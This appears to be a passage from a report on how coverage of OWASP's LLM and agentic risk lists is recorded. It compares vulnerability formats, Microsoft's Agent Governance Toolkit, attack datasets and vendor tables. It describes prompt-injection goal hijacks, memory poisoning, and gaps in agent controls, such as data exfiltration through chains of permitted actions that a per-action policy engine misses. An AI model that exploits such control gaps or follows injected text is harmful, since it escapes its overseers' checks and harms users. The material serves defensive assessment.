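Some of these justifications are easier to verify than others. Alrich (2023), who took part in the working group behind VEX, points out that the last three require the supplier to prove a negative. A customer can look for Java in a list of components, but confirming that no attacker could ever reach a piece of code requires ruling out every route to it. DevGuard, whose software helps companies produce VEX files, tells users to work through the justifications in order because the earlier ones are stronger claims and easier to verify.

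The same reasoning favours a narrow definition of "not applicable" for the AI lists. "The agent has no memory" is like the first justification, and the tester can check it against the design. "Nobody outside the company can write to the agent's memory" is like the fourth, and is worth testing. "Our filter removes poisoned entries" resembles the fifth, but CISA allows that justification only for protections that completely prevent exploitation by known methods and that attackers and users cannot bypass. Few natural-language filters could meet that condition, so a developer who relies on a filter should record it as a control and ask someone to test it.

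VEX has no "out of scope" status because a supplier uses it to describe a product, not a tester's work. CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022) explains that a vulnerability can have only one status for each version of a product. Coverage states can't follow that rule, since the insurer's red team, engineer and auditor correctly gave three different marks to the same version.

The difference can cause errors when software translates one vocabulary into another. DefectDojo, a tool for managing security findings, imports "component not present" as "out of scope", and it uses the same label when the supplier gives no justification. It copies any justification into the finding's description, so a person who opens the finding can see the reason. But a count of findings by label will combine products that lack the component with products whose suppliers gave no justification.

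The **Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT)** is a form on which vendors report how well people with disabilities can use a product. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a US trade association, publishes it. ITI's *Voluntary Product Accessibility Template® (VPAT®)* (2025) has five terms: Supports, Partially Supports, Does Not Support, Not Applicable and Not Evaluated. The Washington Post (2026) uses the same definitions in its accessibility report.

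A vendor uses "Partially Supports" when an evaluation has found that some of the product's functions fail a criterion. The term is easy to confuse with "partly tested", which can describe a product with no failures found so far.

ITI restricts "Not Evaluated" to the strictest of the three levels in the web accessibility guidelines. A vendor that reports on either of the other levels must answer every criterion in it and can't delete individual rows. This prevents a vendor from hiding an awkward criterion by leaving it blank, but it works only because evaluators have usable methods for those criteria. If OWASP imposed the same rule on the AI lists, testers would have to give verdicts on rows they can't adequately test, and many would presumably guess.

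The template also allows vendors to write "Supports" instead of "Not Applicable", because the web guidelines treat a criterion as satisfied when a page has no content it applies to. For example, a site without videos meets the criterion for video captions. This is reasonable for a reader who wants to know whether a page has barriers today. It would be risky for an AI system, because an agent without a memory would pass for memory poisoning. If the company added a memory the following month, the agent could easily keep the pass without being tested.

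The table shows the nearest equivalents, most of which are loose matches. The blanks are as useful as the matches to anyone converting a report.

| Coverage state | XCCDF | VEX | VPAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested with a finding | fail | Affected | Partially Supports or Does Not Support |
| Tested without a finding | pass | Not affected, if the supplier relied on a test | Supports |
| Partly tested | Separate results for each component | None | None |
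| Not yet tested | notchecked, loosely | Under investigation, loosely | Not Evaluated |
| Not applicable | notapplicable | Not affected, component not present | Not Applicable or Supports |
| Out of scope | notselected | None | None, though a vendor may omit a whole level |
| Untestable under the given access | error, if privileges were insufficient | None | None |
| Governance-level | None, though an auditor can record an override | None | None |

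### A record for each mark

A useful record has enough detail for a stranger to understand the mark a year later. The two example records below cover one sub-risk of the insurer's assistant, the possibility that someone altered the model file before installation.

| Field | Outside red team | Build engineer |
|---|---|---|
| List edition and entry | LLM Top 10, 2026 edition, LLM04 Supply Chain | LLM Top 10, 2026 edition, LLM04 Supply Chain |
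| System version | Claims assistant 3.2, with its model, prompts and tools as of 14 September 2026 | Claims assistant 3.2, with its model, prompts and tools as of 14 September 2026 |
| Sub-risk | Altered model file | Altered model file |
| State | Untestable under the given access | Tested with a finding |
| Reason | A genuine file and an altered one could give the same replies | The build system installed an altered file without a warning |
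| Access | Public chat window and two customer accounts | Build system and a test copy of the assistant |
| Evidence | The insurer's email declining to share build records | Build log and the checksums of both files |
| Owner | Head of IT, who can grant access | Platform team, which must add a signature check |
| Date | 18 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 |
| Condition for retesting | The insurer shares its build records | The platform team adds the check |

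Every record should include the list's edition, even though this makes the table repetitive, because entry numbers change between editions. NIST warns that XCCDF results have meaning only in relation to the rules that produced them, and recommends keeping that context with the results if someone separates them from the rules.

"System version" has to cover the assistant's model, instructions and tools as well as the application's version number, because a company can change the model, instructions or tools without releasing new software.

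The access field should describe what the tester could do. NIST's format has a field for the account used in a test and whether it had administrator rights. Someone testing an AI system should also record whether she could see tool calls, read the logs and start new sessions, because this access determines which failures she could have noticed.

An untested row needs evidence too. The evidence for "not applicable" could be a list of components or a design document, and for "out of scope" it could be the relevant contract clause. ITI requires vendors to explain why a criterion doesn't apply, and it would be reasonable to require the same whenever a mark on an AI risk list isn't based on a test.

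The owner is whoever has to act next, which is often not the tester. Naming a person or team can also show that a mark was badly chosen. If a tester writes "untestable" and can't name anyone who could provide the missing access, either she hasn't asked or no access would help. If no access would help, the risk needs a new test method, and she should say so in the reason field so that the insurer doesn't spend money on access it can't use.

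An event is usually a better trigger for retesting than a date. An annual review would leave the engineer's finding unchecked for months after the repair, and would miss a new tool that the company added the day after the review. Some risks also need a date, because a supplier may change a hosted model without telling its customers.

When somebody changes a mark, the old one should stay in the record with the date, the reason and the name of the person responsible, as in an XCCDF override. Otherwise a category could go from "tested with a finding" to "out of scope" between two reports, and a reader of the second report couldn't tell that the flaw might still be there.

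## What published coverage tables claim

Companies publish tables that match their products to the risks on OWASP's lists, and researchers do the same for the attacks in their datasets. The same mark in these tables can be based on very different evidence. Microsoft, the clearest example, has assessed the same software three times and reached a different result each time.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is an open-source package that sits between an AI agent and its tools. When the agent tries to do something, such as delete a file or send a message, the toolkit checks the action against the developer's rules and allows or blocks it. In its launch post of 2 April, Microsoft (2026) said the toolkit includes "evidence collection covering all 10 risk categories" of the Agentic Top 10. Microsoft's documentation makes the stronger claim that the toolkit controls these risks, rather than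 only collecting evidence about them.

### Ten marks of "Covered"

Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Top 10*, a page last updated in March 2026, marks all ten agentic categories "Covered" and names the toolkit components responsible for each. For Cascading Failures, these include circuit breakers, which cut off a failing agent before it can affect others. For Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, the component is a workflow that requires a person's approval for risky actions. Microsoft doesn't define "Covered", but in practice it means that the toolkit has a component intended for the risk, not that the component has been tested against it.

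Microsoft illustrates Agent Goal Hijack with an agent that is only allowed to read data. The agent tries to delete a production database, the toolkit blocks the attempt, and a comment in the sample code describes the hijack as prevented. But the toolkit has stopped only one action. The attacker may still control what the agent is trying to do, and the toolkit will not block the next step if it uses only permitted actions.

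Microsoft describes such a case in *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*. If the rules allow an agent to read a database and send Slack messages, the agent could post the customer list in a public channel. The toolkit judges each action separately, so it doesn't recognise the harmful sequence. Microsoft's summary of Tool Misuse and Exploitation mentions stealing data through read operations, so this example belongs to a category marked "Covered". The toolkit also doesn't detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts the agent's reasoning, a common route to Agent Goal Hijack.

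The evidence for Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities is weaker. Microsoft credits a bill of materials that records where an agent's models, datasets and software packages came from. The file it cites is a specification of what that record should contain. Working code may well exist, but the citation doesn't show it.

### None fully mitigated

A month later, Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications — Coverage Mapping* assessed the toolkit against the LLM list. It rated nine risks as partially covered, one as an "out-of-scope gap" and none as fully mitigated.

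Microsoft used a much stricter method this time. It scanned the code twice, independently, noted the file and line behind each claimed mitigation, and then tried to bypass every one. It doesn't publish the number of attempts or the success rates, and it describes the result as an internal self-assessment, so an outsider can't judge how hard it tried. Even so, it was checking whether the controls work, which it had not done for the agentic page, where it only recorded that they exist.

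Its main finding was that the toolkit often detects a problem without acting on it. The code contains a detector for prompt injection, but the toolkit's ordinary path for an agent's requests never calls it. A token counter warns when an agent exceeds its budget but never stops the agent. Another check compares the agent's output with a baseline, reports any drift, and approves the output anyway. One setting blocks actions when the agent's confidence is too low, but no supported framework supplies a confidence value, so the setting does nothing.

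Microsoft counts six of the ten risks as having this problem but doesn't name them. That count may be too low, since seven rows of its summary table mention a component that is disconnected, only advises or never blocks. The separation is partly deliberate, because Microsoft wants the people who run the toolkit to decide what to enforce. It recommends adding optional connections, which it expects would close gaps in five categories at once. The one existing exception is an adapter for Microsoft's own agent framework, which stops an agent that the toolkit identifies as rogue.

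The two pages overlap enough to compare directly. Microsoft pairs four LLM risks with agentic ones:

| Risk on the LLM page | Mark | Related risk on the agentic page | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Partial | Agent Goal Hijack | Covered |
| Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Partial | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Covered |
| Insecure Plugin Design | Partial | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Covered |
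| Excessive Agency | Partial | Rogue Agents | Covered |

Microsoft describes the supply chain pair as the same risk with a different framing, so a difference between the risks can't explain the different marks. It attributes the difference in marks to the evidence standard, which was "capability presence" for the agentic page, and adds that testing the agentic claims in the same way would probably reveal similar gaps. For example, Microsoft says on the agentic page that the kill switch immediately terminates rogue agents, but reports on the LLM page that only a typed command can trigger it, so a person has to notice the rogue agent first.

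### What the one gap depends on

The "out-of-scope gap" is Model Theft. The toolkit passes requests to models that other companies host, so it can't protect the model files. Microsoft notes that request limits and tool-call logs may indirectly make theft harder, but it doesn't count them as coverage.

Microsoft gave Training Data Poisoning a more generous rating, "Partial", even though training is also outside the toolkit's reach. It based the rating on a component that checks what an agent writes to its memory. That control is sensible, but it addresses a different risk, closer to Memory and Context Poisoning on the agentic list. If Microsoft had applied the same standard to both rows, it would have reported both as gaps or neither.

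The gap also depends on which edition of the list is used. Microsoft cites the 2025 LLM list at the top of the page but uses the 2023 categories, as it explains in a note. Its "LLM06: Partial" therefore refers to Sensitive Information Disclosure, which is LLM02 in both later editions.

Microsoft gives preliminary marks of "Partial" to both categories that were new in 2025. Another 2025 category, Unbounded Consumption, covers both excessive use of a model and attempts to copy it. If it inherits the mark for Model Denial of Service, the same toolkit would have ten partials and no gap on the 2025 list. Microsoft's note instead presents Unbounded Consumption as the new name for Model Theft, which would preserve the gap.

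These marks may also be out of date, because the LLM page describes version 1.1.0 as it stood in April, and Microsoft may have connected some of the detectors since then. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an outside assessment, advises companies to try the toolkit on one non-critical agent, check whether its OWASP mapping produces evidence that their own reviewers accept, and plan explicitly for the gaps that Microsoft documents.

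### A third set of marks

Microsoft published another agentic assessment in *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)*, an undated reference architecture for the same toolkit. It reports eight risks as "Full" and three as "Partial". One of the eight is "ASI11", Agent Untraceability, which Microsoft added and which is not in OWASP's Agentic Top 10. Without it, seven of OWASP's ten entries are full and three are partial.

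The next table sets the two agentic assessments beside limits that Microsoft acknowledges in its other documents.

| Entry | March page | Reference architecture | Limit acknowledged elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Covered, by a policy engine | Full, by blocking set patterns | Does not detect indirect injection that corrupts reasoning |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Covered, by agent identities and trust scores | Full, by access roles and removal of personal data | Does not track or revoke the credentials an agent keeps between tasks |
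| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Covered, by a bill of materials | Partial, because there is no software bill of materials | The scanner for risky packages only reports |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Covered, by access rules and checks across models | Partial, because nothing isolates memory | Does not verify where retrieved documents came from |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Covered, by approval workflows | Partial, because there are no built-in approval workflows | None stated for this risk |

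For ASI04 and ASI09, the two assessments contradict each other about what the toolkit contains. The LLM page supports the March version on both points, since it cites code for generating a software bill of materials and code for requesting a person's approval. The reference architecture may describe an older version or a smaller part of the toolkit, but Microsoft doesn't say which.

The marks for prompt injection and goal hijacking are also hard to reconcile. The reference architecture lists "Full" coverage of Agent Goal Hijack for blocking messages that match set patterns. On the LLM page, Microsoft gives Prompt Injection only "Partial" because its detector matches patterns and doesn't analyze meaning.

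The presence of a component is weak evidence of coverage. In the reference architecture, Microsoft traces two separate incidents to placeholder functions that were supposed to verify trust but approved everything. Someone who checked only whether the toolkit had a verification function would have found one.

A single component can also help with one risk and add to another. The toolkit's audit log has a "Full" rating for Agent Untraceability. But on the LLM page, Microsoft reports that the log stores the complete contents of every tool call by default, including any passwords or personal data, and treats this as a priority problem under Sensitive Information Disclosure.

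### Fourteen of 25 categories in ACE

Researchers who build attack datasets use coverage tables for another purpose, to show how varied their material is. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACE, a dataset of 4,047 recorded sessions in which an AI agent works with real tools, some of them altered to attack it. Each session combines the agent's transcript with a log from the operating system's kernel, the core through which programs open files and use the network. The dataset is meant to test whether the kernel log helps detect attacks that don't show up in the transcript.

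King and colleagues state that ACE spans 14 of 25 OWASP categories. The 25 are the ten entries of the 2025 LLM list and 15 threats from the first version of OWASP's agentic catalogue, so the figure doesn't refer to the Agentic Top 10. Unlike Microsoft, they define their labels:

- *Represented* means that at least one of ACE's attack mechanics falls under the category. A mechanic is a type of attack defined by what it visibly does, such as reading a file of passwords.
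- *Partial* means that ACE captures only the part of the category that leaves traces in the operating system.
- *Out of scope* means that none of ACE's attacks exercises the category.

Eleven categories are represented, three are partial, and eleven are out of scope. Excluding the partial categories lowers coverage from 56% to 44%. King and colleagues state that "represented" means a category is present, not that every variant OWASP names is covered.

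The threshold of one mechanic matters a good deal because seven of the eleven represented categories have only one. Some mechanics also count toward two categories. Resource exhaustion is the only mechanic for Unbounded Consumption on the LLM list and for Resource Overload in the catalogue. Bash command injection, in which the attacker gets the agent to run a system command, is the only one for Excessive Agency and the only one for Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks. If King and colleagues had left out these two mechanics, four categories would not have been marked as represented.

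The number of recorded attacks also varies by family. An attack was confirmed in 1,358 sessions, meaning that it took place and left the expected evidence. Of these sessions, 508 belong to the credential theft family and 35 to the persistence family, in which an attacker tampers with logs or memory to affect later work. All attacks representing Repudiation and Untraceability are in the persistence family, so that category has at most 35 confirmed examples. Three of the 17 combinations of attack and delivery route produced no confirmed attacks because the agent refused to carry them out.

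A detector that performs well on the one attack mechanic representing a category could do much worse on the category's other attacks. King and colleagues trained detectors on some attack families and tested them on a family they had held back. They measured the probability that a detector would rate a random attack session as more suspicious than a random session without an attack, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With both kinds of evidence, XGBoost, a standard classifier, scored 0.988 on familiar families and 0.850 on unfamiliar ones. With only the transcript and other application records, it scored 0.922 on familiar families and 0.703 on unfamiliar ones.

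ACE's "out of scope" combines several reasons, which King and colleagues give in a note beside each category:

| Reason | Categories |
|---|---|
| The attack happens during training, not while the agent runs | Data and Model Poisoning |
| ACE's attacks do not exercise it | System Prompt Leakage; Agent Communication Poisoning; Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems; Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems |
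| The attack targets the retrieval index directly | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| The attack targets a person | Misinformation; Overwhelming Human-in-the-Loop; Human Manipulation |
| The test environment lacks the necessary login and permission services | Identity Spoofing and Impersonation |
| The risk concerns reliability, not security | Cascading Hallucination Attacks |

King and colleagues could probably add System Prompt Leakage without changing their setup, since the transcript would show the leaked text. Its coverage state is "not yet tested." The multi-agent categories would need a new setup because every ACE session has one agent. The last row reflects a disagreement with OWASP about what counts as a security threat, which more work on the dataset would not settle.

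The reason for excluding Misinformation is also too narrow for the 2026 list, which includes false output that misleads programs and agents. ACE's records might capture some of those cases.

### Ten of ten in CWE-bench

CWE-bench, the set of 250 repair tasks, covers all ten categories of the 2025 web list. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count a category as covered when the benchmark includes weakness types that OWASP assigns to it, and the benchmark includes at least two for each category. OWASP assigns 248 types to the ten categories. Of the benchmark's 185 types, 71 are not among them. The other 114 are about 46% of OWASP's total, so a benchmark can cover all ten categories and still omit more than half of the weakness types assigned to them.

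The same problem affects comparisons between benchmarks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that two other benchmarks, PatchEval and Vul4Py, each cover seven of the ten categories, although PatchEval has 39 weakness types and Vul4Py has 60.

They also provide a better measure, the share of each class that the benchmark contains. To calculate it, they sorted all 956 active entries in the CWE catalogue into their own ten classes or a group outside them. The benchmark contains 20 weakness types each from injection and access control, but these are 50% of the 40 injection types and only 16% of the 124 access control types. Across the ten classes, it contains 183 of 694 types, or 26%.

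Even these percentages count types, not the ways each type can occur. The benchmark has 250 tasks for 185 types, so most types appear in only one or two programs. The percentages also don't measure how well AI agents perform. The best agent repaired 67% of the tasks on its first attempt, and 20 tasks were not solved by any agent.

Another 262 catalogue entries fall outside the ten classes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues divide them into groups and consider which ones they could add:

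- Hardware design weaknesses (102) and deliberately malicious code (8) would fit the benchmark's format if someone built suitable tasks.
- Code quality problems (115), user interface weaknesses (9) and the behaviour of machine-learning models (2) don't fit, because no exploit could confirm that a repair worked. Dead code, for instance, doesn't make a program exploitable by itself.
- The remaining 26 entries are too general to place in a single class, though their more specific subtypes have places elsewhere.

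This is more informative than a plain "out of scope" because it separates tasks that nobody has built from tasks that the method can't support. It also gives the size of each group, which shows that hardware and code quality account for most of what is missing.

### Vocabularies of smaller products

Several smaller products have their own agentic tables. Attestix's *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 (2025-2026)* describes software that signs records of what agents did, so that an outsider can later check whether anyone altered them. Sunglasses' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* describes a scanner that checks content for known attack patterns before an agent reads it. Aegis is a set of software controls similar to Microsoft's toolkit. The five entries below show how much the marks differ.

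| Entry | Microsoft, March page | Aegis | Attestix | Sunglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Covered | Partial | Strong-partial | Covered |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Covered | Partial | Record-only | Covered |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Covered | Full | Strong-partial | Gap |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Covered | Full | Record-only | Gap |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Covered | Full | Strong-partial | Gap |

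The products do different jobs, so some disagreement is natural. But Aegis and Sunglasses both rely on pattern matching for Agent Goal Hijack, and Aegis rates its coverage "Partial" while Sunglasses rates its own "Covered". Aegis explains that a paraphrased attack can evade its patterns. Sunglasses may be more thorough, with 856 patterns in total, but it doesn't explain why they amount to coverage.

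Aegis marks six categories "Full" and four "Partial" without defining either term, and "Full" doesn't mean complete. For Tool Misuse, it lists no gaps for declared actions, but notes that its rules don't cover actions an agent takes outside the product's control. A developer who forgets to connect a tool would have no protection for it. Similarly, if a developer installs Microsoft's toolkit but loads no rules, the toolkit allows every action, and its dashboard can still show the agent as governed.

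Attestix uses five labels and reports one "full", six "strong-partial", one "partial", two "record-only" and no "out-of-scope". It doesn't define the boundary between "partial" and "strong-partial", so two people could easily draw it in different places. "Record-only" is much clearer. For Unexpected Code Execution, it means that Attestix records the external calls the agent reports, but doesn't block them or isolate the code. An investigator could use the record after an incident, but it would omit any call that a compromised agent failed to report.

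Overall, Attestix claims only to have a signed record relevant to each of the ten risks, and says it does not claim to have mitigated them all. Some of its marks also depend on features that were not yet available. For example, the mark for Human-Agent Trust Exploitation relies on oversight checks planned for version 0.5, but the current version as of May 2026 was 0.4.0.

Under the same plans, when a manager declares a remaining governance-level risk acceptable, Attestix will show the declaration in blue as an assertion. It will reserve green for facts the software has verified, and will never turn a blue mark green automatically. The manager's signature can prove who made the declaration, but not that it was right.

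Sunglasses marks six categories "Covered", one "Partial" and three "Gap". It describes the three gaps as out of scope for now and says that version 0.3.0 will address them. That version probably won't address all three, because further down the page Sunglasses says that two of them, Cascading Failures and Rogue Agents, are beyond what a pattern scanner can do and refers readers to other companies' products. Only the third gap, inter-agent communication, has a specific plan, which is to scan the messages that agents exchange.

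Sunglasses can also mark a category "Covered" while excluding part of the risk. For agentic supply chain risk, it quotes OWASP's description, which mentions tampered model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). It marks the category "Covered" and then explains that it doesn't scan weights.

Lakera sells security software for AI agents. Its *Security Framework Coverage* uses three columns for each entry on the 2025 LLM list and the Agentic Top 10, rather than overall grades. The first column lists what Lakera's software does while the agent runs, the second lists what it can find by examining the agent's configuration, and the third lists what the customer's own architecture must provide.

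All 20 entries have something in the third column, so Lakera doesn't claim sole responsibility for any of them. For Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, its software can inspect the content of messages that the customer sends through it, but the customer has to authenticate the agents. For Cascading Failures, the customer needs isolation and circuit breakers. Lakera says an empty cell means that the layer is not the main place to address the risk, so the layer may still contribute something. The table has no test results, but a customer could use the third column as a to-do list.

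### Marks from red-teaming tools

A category in a red-teaming tool's results should refer to attacks that someone ran. Attestix names promptfoo and garak as red-teaming tools, and recommends them for preparing a system before release against only two of the listed risks, Agent Goal Hijack and Memory and Context Poisoning.

If a tool labels its attacks by category, a category with no attacks won't appear in the results unless the developers print all ten rows. A customer who sees eight passes may not notice that the list has ten entries. Developers could also fill an empty row with a loosely related attack, for example by giving a supply chain label to a prompt that asks a chatbot which company trained it.

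Tables of controls sometimes list tests too. Microsoft's toolkit includes an evaluator that runs eight attacks against the toolkit's own rules. On the LLM page, Microsoft lists it among the mitigations for Overreliance, the 2023 name for the risk that people trust a model's output too much. The evaluator may reveal a weak rule, but it wouldn't stop anyone from believing a false answer.

### The labels compared

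The last column of the table is an inference from the evidence each source provides.

| Source | Labels | Stated definition | Evidence | Control or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, agentic page | Covered | None | Named components, descriptions and some file locations | Control |
| Microsoft, reference architecture | Full, Partial | None, though each partial mark has a stated gap | Code files | Control |
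| Microsoft, LLM page | Partial, Gap | No general definition, but a list of what is and isn't covered under most risks | Lines of code and attempts to bypass each mitigation | Control, with some testing |
| King and colleagues | Represented, Partial, Out of scope | At least one attack mechanic; only the part visible in the operating system; not exercised | Recorded attack sessions | Material for testing detectors |
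| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | Number of categories; share of each weakness class | Based on OWASP's official assignment of weakness types; share of active CWE entries | Repair tasks with automatic checks | Material for testing AI agents |
| Attestix | Full, Strong-partial, Partial, Record-only, Out-of-scope | None for the grades, though the reasons for "record-only" are clear | Signed records, some of them planned | Mostly records, with some controls |
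| Sunglasses | Covered, Partial, Gap | None, apart from calling gaps out of scope for today | Names of pattern groups | Control |
| Aegis | Full, Partial | None | Features and code locations | Control |
| Lakera | No grade; three columns of responsibilities | An empty cell means the layer is not the main place to address the risk | Descriptions of features | Control, including the customer's own |

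## What is lost when coverage states become one label

Buyers usually see the labels in a coverage table but not the records behind them, so they can't tell how much the labels leave out. An invented assessment avoids this problem because readers can see its whole record.

Suppose an online retailer has a support agent that reads customers' emails, looks up orders, issues refunds of up to €50 and remembers customers' preferences between conversations. The retailer hires a tester for two weeks to assess the agent against the Agentic Top 10, under a contract that excludes suppliers.

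| Entry | State | What happened | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Tested with a finding | Hidden text in an attached receipt made the agent give a customer the attacker's phone number. | The developers repair the agent, and the tester tries again. |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Tested without a finding | In 300 attempts, the tester never obtained an improper refund. | The tester returns when the tools change. |
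| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Partly tested, without a finding | Customers could not see each other's orders. The tester did not try staff accounts. | The tester tries staff accounts. |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Out of scope | The contract excludes suppliers. | The retailer widens the contract or hires someone else. |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Not applicable | The agent has no means of running code. | None, unless the developers add one. |
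| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Tested without a finding | The tester planted false facts in 60 conversations, and none changed a later answer. | The tester returns when the memory changes. |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Not applicable | There is only one agent. | None, unless the retailer adds another. |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Untestable under the given access | The retailer has no test copy of its stock and payment systems. | The retailer pays for a copy or accepts the risk. |
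| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Governance-level, not audited | Employees approve refunds above €50, and nobody has checked how long they have for each one. | An auditor looks at staffing and targets. |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Not yet tested | The two weeks ran out before the tester could study the logs of long runs. | The tester studies the logs. |

Testers could disagree about how to mark ASI08. The retailer has only one agent, but its stock and payment programs act automatically on every refund, so a fault could still spread. A tester who thought a cascade needs several agents would mark the category "not applicable".

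### Five percentages from one record

If a manager at the retailer asks what percentage of the list the tester covered, the record allows at least five answers.

| Answer | What counts as covered | What it is a share of | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Fully tested categories | The whole list | 3 of 10 |
| 40% | Fully and partly tested categories | The whole list | 4 of 10 |
| 50% | Fully and partly tested categories | Categories that apply to the agent | 4 of 8 |
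| 80% | Fully and partly tested categories | Categories that apply, are in the remit and are testable with this access | 4 of 5 |
| 100% | Any category with a test or a stated reason for having none | The whole list | 10 of 10 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the rows measure different things. A manager who wants to know how much the testing revealed about the agent should look at the 50%, or at the stricter figure of 38%, which counts only the three fully tested categories out of eight. The 80% is more useful for judging whether the tester used her two weeks well. The 100% measures only documentation, since a tester who ran no tests but gave ten good reasons for skipping them would also score 100%.

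Exclusions can raise the percentage without any further testing. Starting from 4 of 8, the tester can drop ASI04 because it is out of scope, which leaves 4 of 7, or 57%. Then dropping ASI08 raises the figure to 67%, and dropping ASI09 raises it to 80%. If the retailer then amends the contract to exclude Rogue Agents, the figure becomes 4 of 4, or 100%. If the tester instead studied the logs and completed the missing Rogue Agents test, the figure would be 5 of 5, also 100%. A reader who sees only the percentage can't tell whether the retailer amended the contract or the tester completed the test.

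Always dividing by ten would prevent this. The amended contract would leave the figure at 40%, and the extra test would raise it to 50%. But a fixed denominator penalises simple systems. An agent that has no memory, can't run code and never communicates with other agents could score at most 70%, however thoroughly someone tested it.

A summary of the findings can be just as selective. "No issue found in nine of ten categories" is true, because only ASI01 has a finding, but the tester fully tested only two of those nine, partly tested one and did not test the other six. A rival company could truthfully claim from the same record that the agent failed in a third of the fully tested categories.

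### Safe or neglected

Reading "no issue found in nine of ten" as "nine of ten are safe" treats untested categories as if they had passed testing. For example, the tester found no issue under Cascading Failures because she had nowhere to look for one.

A reader who takes a low count in test data as a sign of low risk could overlook some of the most serious flaws. In OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), Software Supply Chain Failures has the fewest occurrences in the contributed data but the highest average scores for how easily attackers can exploit known flaws and how much damage they can do. OWASP attributes the low count to difficulties in testing, and says that practitioners overwhelmingly voted the category a top concern.

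Aram Hovsepyan, a core team member of an OWASP project on how well organisations manage software security, makes the general point in an article on Kapernikov's website that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". That is a little too strong for the categories the tester examined fully. Her 300 failed attempts to get an improper refund are evidence that such refunds are hard to get, though they don't rule them out. For ASI04, she has no evidence either way.

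Other readers make the opposite mistake and treat every untested category as a weakness or a sign of neglect. The retailer's board might see that the tester examined only four categories and demand work on the other six. Two of those describe failures that this agent can't have, so money spent on them would be wasted. The suppliers may also be fine, if the purchasing department examined them last month under a separate contract. The board would be blaming the tester for staying within limits that the retailer set.

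Even a reader who avoids both mistakes loses the information in the last column of the table. Suppose someone copies the six categories into the retailer's task system as "untested" and assigns them all to the security team. The team can study the logs for ASI10, but it can't decide how many refunds an employee should have to approve in an hour. An auditor would know what to ask about ASI09, but since nobody has told one, the task will probably wait until somebody closes it as "not a security issue".

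The access problem can last for years. Next year's tester will have the same two weeks and still no test copy, and will mark ASI08 "untested" again. The person who controls the budget may never learn that a specific purchase would make it possible to test that risk.

### Rank and the risk to one system

When a category has no test result, people may judge its priority by its place on the list instead. The retailer might put off Rogue Agents because it is tenth, or worry about Unexpected Code Execution because it is fifth, even though the agent can't run code.

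OWASP ranks risks across many systems, and the test data for the current web list came from more than 2.8 million applications. The ranking takes into account how exploitable and damaging the flaws are, as well as how common they are. Broken Access Control is first, with weaknesses in an average of 3.73% of the applications, while Cryptographic Failures is fourth, with 3.80%. These figures don't show whether a particular online shop checks its customers' permissions properly.

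A company might still turn the ranks into a score, with ten points for ASI01, nine for ASI02 and so on down to one for ASI10. The four categories that the tester examined would earn 32 of the 55 points, or 58%. The increase over the plain 40% comes entirely from OWASP's order, not from anything about the retailer, even though the weighted score looks more careful. The agent can issue refunds of up to €50 on its own, and the retailer's employees approve larger ones, so Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, ranked ninth, could easily cost the retailer more than Tool Misuse, ranked second.

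### What OWASP says about full coverage

OWASP warned toolmakers against claiming full coverage of its 2021 web list and gave Insecure Design as its example, a category that covers decisions developers make before they write any code. If a bank lets customers reset a password by giving their mother's maiden name, the page may work exactly as intended, so a scanner has no error to find, but anyone who knows the name can get into the account.

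A tester can sometimes find the effects of a bad design, but NVISO points out that an outsider often can't tell whether a design decision or a coding error caused them. It also says that a penetration test shortly before launch comes too late to prevent design flaws. It recommends threat modelling, in which people work out, while still designing a system, how someone could attack it.

Insecure Design fell from fourth to sixth on the 2025 web list. OWASP says that two other categories overtook it and that threat modelling has noticeably improved across the industry.

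OWASP's comments on testing in the introduction to its 2025 edition support the same conclusion, though it doesn't repeat the warning about full coverage there. It says there are important risks "that we may never be able to reliably test", and it expects logging and alerting problems always to be underrepresented in its data. If some of the listed risks have no reliable test, a toolmaker who reports 100% coverage must be defining coverage loosely, perhaps as loosely as in the last row of the retailer's percentages.

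### Coverage percentages in endpoint security

For years, many vendors of ordinary security software have advertised what percentage of the attack techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue their products detect. Version 11 lists 191 techniques, which are general methods such as stealing passwords from an operating system. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) examined whether this percentage is a good measure of security.

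Virkud and colleagues studied endpoint detection products, which watch laptops and servers for signs of an attack. These products rely largely on rules that each search for a particular activity, such as a program erasing the system's logs. Vendors label most rules with the ATT&CK techniques they relate to. The researchers collected the labelled rules of three commercial products in October 2022 and counted a technique as covered if a product had at least one rule for it.

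| Product | Labelled rules | Techniques covered | Share of 191 | Share with high-risk rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | No risk scores available |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% |

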